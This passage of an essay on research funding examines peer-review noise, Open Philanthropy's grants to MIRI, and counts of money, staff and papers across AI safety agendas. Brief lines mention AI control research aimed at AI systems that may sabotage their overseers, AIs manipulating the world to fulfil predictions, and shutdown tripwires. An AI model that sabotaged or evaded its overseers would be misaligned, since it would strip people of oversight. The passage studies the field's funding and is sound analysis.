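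*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) uses this story to introduce a more systematic comparison. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder, typically appoints scientists for five years and lets them change direction at any time. If it doesn't renew them, it funds them for two more years while they look for other money. NIH grants usually last three to five years and pay for a specified project. The researchers compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of early-career prizes who still depended on outside grants, mostly from the NIH. They dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group and gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists.

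The study's preferred estimate is that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's output of papers by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 97%. It also led to more failures, with HHMI scientists publishing 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They also moved further from their old topics. The extra failures are hard to explain by HHMI simply picking better scientists, although it may have picked bolder ones.

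The two groups' output was about the same for the first three years, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. Even the lenient three-year review in the earlier worked example would have come too early to show any benefit. HHMI seems to have understood this, because publications had no clear effect on whether scientists passed their first review but strongly affected whether they passed the second.

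This supports the view that the rules of review affect what researchers do, and that difficult work doesn't fail only because it is difficult. But HHMI's scientists got longer terms, more freedom, better feedback and more money all at once, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the longer terms. They also didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded researchers.

This is also difficult to apply to alignment because HHMI gave freedom to scientists who had already succeeded by standards that any biologist would accept. It looked for people who had a high-impact paper of their own, and saw NIH grants as a sign that they could run a laboratory. An alignment theorist whose whole agenda is hard to judge might never qualify for that freedom from a funder like HHMI.

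### Two committees, one paper

Some rejections are due to chance rather than novelty or respectability. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see whether they would agree. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Random decisions would have produced 35% disagreement. In both years, one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 rate to 16%.

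The committees' decisions came closer to chance as the bar rose:

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | The same figure if both chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |
| 22.7% (actual) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |

The bottom row covers the papers that the two committees chose for special presentation. One chose 29 and the other 25, and they had only three in common.

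Grant programmes can be more selective than NeurIPS. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute funded about one in eight of the proposals it received. If its reviewers were no more consistent than the NeurIPS committees, a different panel would probably have replaced more than six in ten of the winners. Grant reviewers may well be more or less consistent than that, but either way, one rejection is very weak evidence that a funder dislikes an agenda.

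An applicant's own sense of injustice isn't much better evidence. In a survey of the 2021 authors, the median author gave their paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint papers was better. Even if funders were perfectly fair, many rejected alignment researchers would believe they had been misjudged.

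Noise has one advantage over bias because it gives people another chance. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, argue that if reviewers make mistakes, it may be better for them to make different ones, so that the same kind of paper doesn't lose every time. A proposal with a one-in-four chance at each of four funders has about a 68% chance of persuading at least one if they judge independently. If all four share the same view of good research, applying to more than one adds very little. An agenda that most people find odd therefore depends heavily on funders disagreeing with one another.

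Chance can still end a line of work. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the research behind them. A rejected conference paper is easier to rescue because the work is already done.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 reviewers' scores with later citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores didn't correlate with citations seven years later. All of these papers had scored fairly well, which makes a relationship harder to find. Among the 680 rejected papers that they could trace, there was a weak correlation of 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than strong ones. A funder with the same abilities could safely reject the worst proposals but would have little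 idea which of the rest to back.

Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers confident and also attract citations. Of all the findings in these studies, this one probably comes closest to measuring legibility. Clarity may be a real scientific virtue, because other people can build on a paper they understand. Or the wider field may share the reviewers' preference for work that is easy to judge, in which case citations have the same bias as the reviews.

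### What changes in alignment

Medical researchers may argue over a proposal, but they broadly agree on what would count as success, such as a treatment that helps patients. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement for the systems they worry about most. If someone repeated Wang and colleagues' study with alignment papers, the citations would come largely from the researchers whose choice of problems is in dispute. People who run experiments on language models will mostly cite other experiments, and a neglected proof that turns out to matter in twenty years would have as few citations now as one that never does.

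Novelty is also a poor proxy for a lack of respectability. MIRI's work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements builds on long-established logic and probability theory, so it might score as quite conventional on a count of new journal pairings. An experiment that applied methods from neuroscience to a language model might score as highly novel and easily find a backer. The medical school experiment's result about distance is more useful, because distance from the reviewer is a reasonable measure of how unfamiliar a proposal is. That result is a reason not to assume that unfamiliarity always lowers a score.

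These studies provide almost no evidence on whether funders turn down applicants they would be embarrassed to back. The medical school and NeurIPS in 2021 both hid applicants' names, which suited their purposes but removed the information that would embarrass a backer. A funder could test for this effect by sending reviewers the same proposal under different names and institutions. To test for fit, it could also send some reviewers a version that describes the same mathematics in the language of machine learning. The reviewers would need to include grantmakers without a technical background as well as specialists like those who assessed MIRI's papers in 2016.

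The main obstacle would be sample size. Even with 166 papers, Cortes and Lawrence could only estimate that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and a little over 60% of the first committee's choices. Technical alignment is a small field, and many of its researchers would recognise each other's proposals with the names removed. A trial of realistic size could probably detect a large penalty for an embarrassing name, but might easily miss a modest one that still mattered over ten years of applications.

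## The reviews that decided MIRI's funding

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is probably the closest thing alignment has to these experiments. The foundation published its method and many of its reviewers' comments, and MIRI wrote down in advance how it expected the reviewers to react. A few years earlier, one of the three people who decided the 2016 grant had advised donors not to give to MIRI.

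### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published a conversation between Holden Karnofsky, then its co-director, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Singularity Institute. Tallinn hoped the institute would develop safety tools such as "tripwires", which would shut an AI down if it strayed from expected behaviour. He admitted that it was hard to say what such tools were worth so long before anyone might need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

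In May 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the institute, which wanted to work out how to give a very powerful AI goals that were good for people. He had three objections to the plan:

- Even if 100 brilliant experts had checked the argument that an AI's goals were safe, he thought switching it on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in disaster. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.
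- The institute assumed that advanced AI would be an agent acting on its own goals. Karnofsky thought it could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the user.
- He put the chance that the institute's idea of "Friendly" goals would turn out to be irrelevant or meaningless at over 90%.

A funder who cared nothing for appearances could have made all three objections. But his complaints about the organisation had more to do with whether outsiders could recognise its merit. He wanted more impressive endorsements, and thought the institute could have tested itself by "aiming for objectively impressive accomplishments" but had passed up chances to do so. He suggested harmless inventions that others could recognise as innovative, particularly ones that would sell. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him.

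A successful product would have shown that the staff were competent, but not that their theory of safe goals was right. Karnofsky still had a good reason to ask for something like it, because a group whose main ideas can't be tested for decades needs some other way to find out whether it is fooling itself. He doesn't seem to have been motivated by embarrassment about the subject, since he called reducing the risk of human extinction a fairly promising cause and suggested that donors save their money for other organisations working on it.

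Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and told Karnofsky that his complaints were generally either correct or not yet clearly answered in the institute's writing. In a longer reply, he conceded that the institute's arguments were often vague and that it hadn't tried hard to get endorsements, but he thought commercial inventions would be a distraction. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that tool AI had hidden dangers too, and that making it safe would take the same kind of expert. The following year the institute became MIRI and turned to technical research, eventually producing some papers that reviewers could read. Karnofsky's critique may have encouraged the change, but Muehlhauser said he had begun reforming the institute before it appeared.

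### How the 2016 review worked

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. He and two programme officers, Daniel Dewey and Nick Beckstead, decided on MIRI's grant. Beckstead had commented on a draft of the 2012 critique.

MIRI submitted for review five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, all from its agent foundations agenda. Four were about assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. The other was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. The foundation had asked for work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. It also wanted to avoid papers written with Paul Christiano, who was now one of its technical advisers.

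*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which Beckstead said that outside reviewers would judge how novel, difficult and well argued the results were. The foundation's four advisers, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, would judge how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would make AI safer.

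Open Philanthropy recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Two advisers read each of the four written papers. The fifth result, logical induction, hadn't been written up and MIRI wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then discussed everything at a day-long meeting.

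This was a sensible way to divide the work, but it left the four advisers and the foundation's staff to judge relevance.

### The verdict and its exception

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. In the foundation's summary, its advisers thought the total output was about what they would expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" in one to three years. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone. But the sample left out at least one paper that Nate Soares, MIRI's director, expected outside reviewers to like much better.

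The foundation concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risks of AI compared with other research the foundation could support. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal.

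The exception was "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. HOL is a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Results going back to Kurt Gödel show that such a system can't fully establish its own reliability, but the paper implemented a limited form of self-trust. A reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done it, although according to the outside review, the paper didn't try the method on a realistic example.

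Soares had given this paper only a 10% chance of a good outside review, partly because he remembered it as leaving out the connection to AI. Leaving that out may have helped. The paper appeared at a conference on theorem proving, an established field, so a reviewer had similar work to compare it with. It may also simply have been the best of the five papers.

### Why the grant was small

All three channels of legibility pressure appear in the foundation's published reasons, along with plain doubt about whether the research mattered.

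The difficulty of evaluating MIRI's research both hurt and helped its case for funding. The foundation said that to renew the grant after two years it would probably need a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for the research, impressive results from MIRI's new machine-learning agenda, or some other kind of success. That gave MIRI a reason to do work that outsiders could evaluate more easily. But the foundation also thought its low opinion of MIRI's work on agent foundations might be wrong, because so few people were qualified to judge it, and this was one of its main reasons for giving MIRI anything.

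The reputational risk of being associated with MIRI was more clearly a disadvantage. The foundation thought MIRI often communicated in "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", and that this had made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of alignment, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being linked to MIRI. It was worried about the reputation of the whole subject. It also chose the grant amount that it felt would best convey its attitude to MIRI. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* adds that a large grant might have looked like too strong an endorsement when the foundation had made few others in the area.

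The foundation also disliked MIRI's lack of machine-learning experience and its limited contact with universities. But it expected traditional funders to neglect MIRI for being unusual, which made its own money more useful. It also wanted some people in the field to look for ways standard approaches could go wrong.

The advisers generally didn't think that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced the leading AI systems, so this objection looks stronger now than it did in 2016.

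The foundation said it refused the larger grant primarily because it had doubts about the research. There is no obvious reason to disbelieve this, but the foundation also thought a case could be made for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year. With a range that wide, worries about signalling and reputation could have changed the amount considerably without affecting anyone's opinion of the mathematics.

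### Advisers with their own approach

That same year, the four advisers and two other researchers wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on safety problems in machine-learning systems. When MIRI (2016) announced its own grant, it noted that Open Philanthropy had already expressed interest in funding work related to the paper.

The foundation asked advisers who were promoting one approach whether it should fund a competing one. They may have been the best judges available, because few people at the time both understood machine learning and took the risks of advanced AI seriously, and anyone who did probably had ideas about what to work on. But the advisers could have been completely honest and still have undervalued work very different from their own.

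One adviser's review of "Inductive Coherence", one of the papers on mathematical uncertainty, shows how hard it is to separate expertise from preference. The adviser was more interested in research on Q-learning, a popular way of training AI by trial and error that tends to make systems overestimate how good their options are. Other researchers had recently found a correction that also improved the performance of modern systems. The adviser thought good research on the subject should normally look like this. That standard is reasonable, but a theory of ideal reasoning could hardly meet it. Soares replied that MIRI would add little to such work because machine-learning researchers were already well placed to do it.

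The outside reviewers had no obvious stake in a rival alignment agenda, and they were mostly unimpressed too. Their reviews are good evidence that the papers were weak as computer science, but much weaker evidence about the papers' relevance, which nobody had asked the reviewers to judge.

Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might reflect a deeper understanding of the alignment problem. His case fits the complaint about legibility better than the medical school experiment does, since the reviewers closest to a proposal's subject gave the lowest scores in that experiment. But he is only one person, and his earlier collaboration with MIRI could also have made him more sympathetic.

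### What MIRI predicted and how it replied

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated how the outside reviewers would respond to each written paper. He warned that his numbers were rough.

| Paper | Chance of a bad / middling / good review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was impressed, but one liked the general area |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | 35% / 57% / 8% | One found problems in the proofs; the other thought it added very little |
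| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive |

Soares's predictions were about right for "Inductive Coherence" and too pessimistic for the theorem-proving paper. He had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in "Asymptotic Convergence" incorrect. A reviewer then said the result's validity couldn't be established because of problems in the proofs, though these could probably be fixed. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications, so in this case having to satisfy an outsider improved the work.

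MIRI had also warned the foundation that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much longer discussions, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the reviews contained little information about its progress. For example, if a reviewer has an 80% chance of being unimpressed by real progress and a 90% chance of being unimpressed by none, an unimpressed review should hardly change a funder's mind. But MIRI would also have had no practical way to show most funders that it was succeeding. The foundation said it knew of no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having.

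Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust reviews that reward difficulty. He thought progress at this stage meant getting clearer about the problems. He expected any technique that ended up in a safe AI to have a very simple core, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem. He saw MIRI's harder-looking proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. Some important ideas do look obvious afterwards, but so do many unimportant ones, and his argument doesn't help a funder tell them apart.

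Soares agreed with many of the criticisms. He didn't find "Inductive Coherence" or "Asymptotic Convergence" very compelling on their own either, and thought the interesting part was how they related to each other. He described MIRI's approach as "picking low-hanging fruit on strange branches". MIRI deliberately looked for problems that didn't suit established fields, so its poor fit with academic reviewers was partly a choice.

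Soares thought the main disagreement was about matters the papers couldn't settle. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first.

MIRI accepted that it might have explained its work poorly, or that the papers' importance might have been hard to see from the papers alone. Soares later said he had done a poor job of answering Dewey's questions until late in the review. He had let the discussion focus on which specific AI failures the research would prevent, although MIRI mostly didn't choose its problems that way. Partway through the review, Dewey wrote up what he had learned, and Soares found that many of his own ideas hadn't come across.

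Better explanations could have made MIRI easier to evaluate. But Dewey had a background in alignment and spent 100 hours on the agenda, which must be far more than most applicants can expect. When that much effort isn't enough, a funder has some reason to suspect that the case is weak.

### Logical induction

The result that only Dewey and Christiano had seen became MIRI's best argument for more money. It addresses a gap in ordinary probability theory, which effectively assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. The theory therefore assigns a probability of 1 to every provable statement, even if the proof would take billions of years to find. Real reasoners have to guess, so someone who can't calculate a very distant digit of π should probably give it about a one in ten chance of being 5.

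Such guesses should be logically consistent, so the chance that the digit is 5 and the chance that it is 3 can't add up to more than 1. They should also reflect observed patterns, such as the known digits of π occurring about equally often. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method for keeping guesses logically consistent and "Asymptotic Convergence" gave one for learning from patterns, but Soares explains that the simple methods for each were incompatible.

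Logical induction does both. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary betting market on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing to reflect a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could exploit it, so over time the prices have to reflect the pattern. The method is far too slow for practical use. It is meant to describe good reasoning under these limits.

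The outside reviewers had thus seen two modest papers without the result that MIRI thought made them worthwhile. This is a fairly clear case where how well research could be evaluated depended on when it was reviewed. The foundation knew about the result, but said it would remain uncertain about its value until MIRI had written it up.

### Dewey's estimate

In 2017 Dewey, who led the foundation's technical AI safety work, gave his own view of the main part of agent foundations, which aims to describe good reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. He thought this work, if it reached maturity, had about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, and he would have said about 20% if researchers did little other alignment work. He was more hopeful about training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and thought success there would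 leave less for MIRI's theory to contribute.

Some of his reasons were technical. For example, he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to design an AI system or fix a problem in one. But he also put weight on how few AI researchers had become strong advocates of the work. He took this as evidence that the research was less promising, and he thought unpopular research would do less to attract people to the field.

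Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, was a significant advance in philosophy, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. He blamed social dynamics and poor communication. He didn't excuse AI researchers' lack of interest in MIRI's other work in the same way, because a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated the decision theory thought well of it, while the foundation's advisers had studied the other work and remained doubtful.

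This is some of the best evidence in the episode that good conceptual work can go unrecognised, since it comes from a funder with little reason to flatter MIRI. It also shows how much recognition depends on finding a few competent people willing to look closely. Dewey concluded that MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the approach, and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### The renewal and later grants

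In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times the previous annual rate. It had two main reasons for acting sooner than expected. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's research. It had also made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement. Open Philanthropy said it was still sceptical, on balance, because of its advisers' opinions, but the case that MIRI had a "nontrivial chance" of producing something extremely valuable now seemed much more robust.

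The increase depended on MIRI raising an equal amount from other donors, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017). Even so, it was generous by the foundation's standards at the time. That year, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave $2.4 million over four years, or $600,000 a year, for safety research connected with the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, home to what it called one of the world's preeminent deep-learning labs.

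| Year | General support for MIRI | Period | How the foundation explained the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Doubts about the research, weighed against MIRI's other merits |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | A very positive review and less concern about signalling |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgement |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | A committee's combined judgement |

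These four grants total about $14.6 million. The foundation also gave MIRI $150,000 for a programme to retrain people for AI safety work. Other money only passed through MIRI, including $100,000 from Open Philanthropy for AI Impacts, a separate project on strategic questions about AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* mentions no new technical review. The foundation said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that its committee for effective altruism support had set the amount. It gave the same explanation in 2020, for what appears to have been its last general grant to MIRI. MIRI (2020) reported that this grant and the rest of the 2019 money together came to $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding, and it was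 now paying MIRI nearly three times the annual amount it had refused to give in 2016.

MIRI then held no formal fundraiser until 2025. *MIRI’s 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) attributes this to the major support MIRI received in 2020 and 2021 and to its decision to scale back alignment research. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to explain why MIRI scaled back that research.

In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Good Ventures, gave MIRI $10 million (MIRI, *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*, 2026). By then the institute had turned from technical research to warning the public about superintelligent AI, so the gift is poor evidence of what he thinks of agent foundations.

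### Whether the filter corrected itself

With the 2017 renewal, the foundation seems to have corrected its own filtering mistake. It had decided against making a large grant, admitted that it might be wrong, and changed course a little over a year later when it got new evidence. The researchers in the worked example of annual reviews had no similar chance to be reconsidered.

However, both published reasons for the renewal are partly about legibility. The new reviewer's opinion had so much influence partly because other machine-learning researchers respected the reviewer. The worry about signalling faded because of grants to other people, which had nothing to do with the quality of MIRI's work. The renewal therefore suggests that legibility pressure helped keep the first grant small, and shows that a funder can later relax that pressure.

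One enthusiastic review could also have been luck. If each suitable reviewer had a 10% chance of loving logical induction, a funder who asked ten of them would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one enthusiast. Relying on that one enthusiast would be a bad way to measure average opinion, but it may be a reasonable way to choose projects that have a small chance of being extremely valuable.

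MIRI was also unusually able to wait for a better verdict. When the foundation reviewed it in 2016, MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve and expected at least $1.6 million that year from other sources. A lone theorist with the same ideas and no savings might have left the field before the favourable reviewer appeared. The correction depended on donors who had funded MIRI without first seeking academic reviews.

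The later grants are harder to explain by legibility, at least in the usual sense, because funding grew without any newly published evidence about the research. Trust in MIRI's staff is a plausible explanation. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had praised MIRI for sharing its values, especially effective altruism. A theorist from outside that community couldn't have relied on the same goodwill.

It isn't clear that the extra money went to better work. MIRI's main focus was technical research until about 2022, according to *MIRI’s 2025 Fundraiser* (2025). In the discussion of that document, an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, though the employee still thought it had been the right bet. If this account is accurate, Open Philanthropy was most cautious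 about funding MIRI when MIRI was doing some of its best research, and its most generous support came just before an expensive research push that failed.

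## Counts of money, people and papers

MIRI is only one institute, and the clearest records of its funding come from a single foundation. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which covers the year to November 2025, is the fullest recent list of what everyone else works on. Apart from its separate entries for AI companies, it lists 772 papers, blog posts and other outputs under 74 technical safety research agendas. Nine of the agendas and 65 of the outputs (about 8%) come under "theory", the heading that includes agent foundations.

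So theory is small, but it is much harder to say whether it has shrunk, or why. Comparing the review with earlier editions gives some idea. It is the third in an annual series, after *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* in 2023 and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. The reviewers warn that they aren't specialists in most of the work and spent only about two hours on each entry in 2025. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for the 2025 edition and funds many of the agendas in it.

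### Money

In 2015, the Future of Life Institute gave $7 million to 37 teams, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Ten years later, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million, nearly six times as much, for technical safety research in a single call for proposals covering 21 research areas.

When a field grows this fast, an agenda's share of the money can fall while the amount it receives rises. As an invented example, suppose theory received a third of the field's money in 2015 and a tenth in 2025. Theorists could fairly complain that their share had dropped by 70%. Funders could fairly reply that theory's funding had risen from $2.3 million to $4 million, which would matter more to a researcher who needs a salary.

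A single large programme can also change which area appears better funded. The 2023 edition gives at least a rough figure for the resources behind ten of its 18 theory entries. By far the largest is "very roughly" £50 million, mostly from the British government, for work led by David Dalrymple. He wants an AI to make its plans inside a detailed simulation of the world and prove that they respect limits set by people. The seven smallest amounts total about $1.8 million. The same edition gives a figure of around $20 million for tests of what AI models can do, usually called evals, not counting new government efforts. Theory therefore had much more money than evals if Dalrymple's programme counts as theory, and probably less if it doesn't. The 2024 edition moved that programme to a different heading.

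Figures for small agendas can be misleading in other ways. Question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI), led by Tamsin Leake, is an attempt to write an AI's goal entirely in formal mathematics. The 2023 edition lists at least $438,000 for it, and the 2024 edition lists $55,000. The second figure covers only funding announced in 2023 and 2024, so the drop doesn't show that funding collapsed. Either most of the $438,000 came before 2023 or the reviewers missed it the second time.

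The 2024 edition also lists about three people and $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy's project to build a mathematical theory of agents that covers both people and AIs. It lists about nine people and $6.4 million for Redwood Research's work on control, which looks for safe ways to use AI systems that may be trying to sabotage their overseers. That is around $41,000 per person for the learning-theoretic agenda and $711,000 for control. Some of the gap may reflect what funders prefer, but experiments on AI models also need engineers and computing power.

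Arb Research didn't collect funding totals in 2025, but its review still names funders. Coefficient Giving, the field's main foundation, is among the funders of at least 26 of the 74 agendas, but only one of the nine theory agendas, Kosoy's. This is almost no evidence that the foundation avoids theory, because the review names no funder for seven of the nine theory agendas, compared with six of the other 65. One of those six is control, which certainly had funding the year before. Among the agendas with a named funder, Coefficient Giving supports one of the two theory agendas and at least 25 of the other 59.

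### Which agendas disappeared

The 2023 edition has 18 entries under theory and the 2025 edition has nine. Much of the drop comes from the way the reviewers rearranged their list, rather than from theory research ending.

Matching the entries by subject and by the people named gives a less dramatic result. The other column covers the 2023 entries on understanding, controlling and supervising AI models.

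| What happened by 2025 | Theory entries from 2023 | Other entries from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject still has an entry | 10 | 22 |
| No entry, or no public output | 8 | 9 |
| Total | 18 | 31 |

By this count, 56% of the theory entries survived, compared with 71% of the others. Legibility pressure would produce a difference in this direction, but with so few entries it could easily be chance. Several of the matches are also debatable, and changing two of them would remove most of the gap.

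Five of the ten surviving theory entries are still listed under theory, including Kosoy's agenda, Wentworth's work on whether different minds arrive at the same concepts, and the Alignment Research Center's attempt to find mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. The other five moved out of theory. Two of them, Dalrymple's programme and a similar plan for provably safe systems, are now part of an agenda called "Guaranteed-Safe AI". The remaining three, on cooperation and groups of agents, roughly match work now listed under a heading for systems with several AIs.

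Of the eight that didn't survive, one belonged to the company Conjecture, which Arb Research describes as active but with no public safety research that year. Another, which used causal models to study what gives an AI an incentive to misbehave, lost its entry, but the review still lists a "Causal Incentives Working Group" among Google DeepMind's safety teams. A third tried to formalise the boundary between an agent and its environment. Chris Lakin, who worked on it full-time, has a different piece in the 2025 list.

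The fourth was shard theory, which holds that an AI's behaviour may come from many competing influences picked up in training, as a person's may. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, an overview from about 2022, gives four to six people for what seems to be the same project, and the 2023 edition gives four. By then the shard theory results that drew praise were experiments on the insides of AI models. Alex Turner, one of the two researchers named for it, appears in the 2025 edition under Google DeepMind and several empirical agendas. The lists can't show whether a theorist moved to work that outsiders find easier to judge or the theory led to experiments, as it should.

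The remaining four agendas seem to have disappeared: QACI, a group studying Soares's "sharp left turn", a project on defining disempowerment, and another on stopping AIs from manipulating the world to make their predictions come true. In 2023 they had about eight people and $800,000 in total. None had more than about three people, so one departure could have ended any of them. The sharp-left-turn group had already published a postmortem by the 2023 edition, which suggests that its members had reconsidered the work themselves.

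The 2025 edition was also less likely to give such projects an entry. Arb Research says its agendas are now "less charisma-based and more about solution type", so a theorist with a distinctive personal programme could lose an entry while keeping the same grants and doing the same work.

Agendas that were highly visible and easy for outsiders to understand also disappeared from the list. The most expensive project in the 2023 edition was Superalignment, OpenAI's effort to build and align an AI that could do alignment research. It had about 30 people and some $100 million worth of computing power. By 2025 OpenAI had no named successor and, according to Arb Research, no public alignment agenda. An estimated 2 to 20 people elsewhere still work on one of its ideas, using weaker models to supervise stronger ones. Elicit, a company that hoped to make AI safer by supervising each step of its reasoning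 instead of only the result, had $9 million in 2023 and has no entry in the 2025 edition.

Some agendas that seem to disappear have only changed names. *Appendices to the live agendas*, published alongside the 2023 edition, lists debate in a "graveyard" of ideas that seemed dead, with a note that people now called it something else. Debate has its own entry again in the 2025 edition, with six outputs. New entries can also resemble older work. One of the four theory agendas without a 2023 counterpart is about how an AI that rewrites itself could keep its goals, which is close to the problem of self-trust in a paper MIRI submitted for review in 2016.

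### How many people

The three editions give rough estimates of full-time staff. The question marks are the reviewers' own.

| Agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| QACI | 3? | 1–10 | No entry |
| Control | 10? | 9 | 5–50 |
| How networks change during training | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |
| Reverse-engineering networks | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
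| Training models to give better outputs | About 1,000 | 1,000+ | Over 500 |

In his brain-like AGI safety agenda, Steven Byrnes is trying to work out how the brain produces social and moral instincts, so that people could build something similar into an AI. The agenda is highly conceptual, and one funder, the Astera Institute, has supported it in all three editions. A single steady backer seems to be enough for an agenda of this size.

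The last row covers the ordinary methods companies use to make chatbots behave, such as training on people's ratings. The number of people in this row appears to have halved, but this is almost certainly a change in the guess, since Arb Research says only that the number is over 500 "in some sense". If the estimates can be that wrong for the largest group in the field, a change from two to three people in a small group is weak evidence that it grew.

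The table suggests that the surviving theoretical agendas stayed small while some empirical ones grew. Arb Research estimates that the field is growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, an agenda whose staff stays the same size loses about 31% of its share of the field in two years. This can happen without anyone rejecting a theorist, although funders may have contributed by paying mainly for newcomers in other areas.

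Adding up the estimates doesn't give a reliable total. Arb Research's lowest estimates for agendas for looking inside AI models add up to 384 people, and those for evals to at least 361. Together they exceed the roughly 600 people that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives for all technical safety research. One reason is that Arb Research can count the same person under several agendas. For instance, it gives the same estimate and apparently the same names for "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability".

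### What they publish

The 772 outputs in the 2025 edition divide as follows:

| Heading | Agendas | Outputs | Share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and controlling models from their behaviour ("black-box") | 25 | 222 | 29% |
| Looking inside models ("white-box") | 14 | 202 | 26% |
| Evals | 12 | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 9 | 65 | 8% |
| Systems with several AIs | 6 | 62 | 8% |
| Using AI to solve the problem | 5 | 25 | 3% |
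| Safety by construction | 3 | 13 | 2% |

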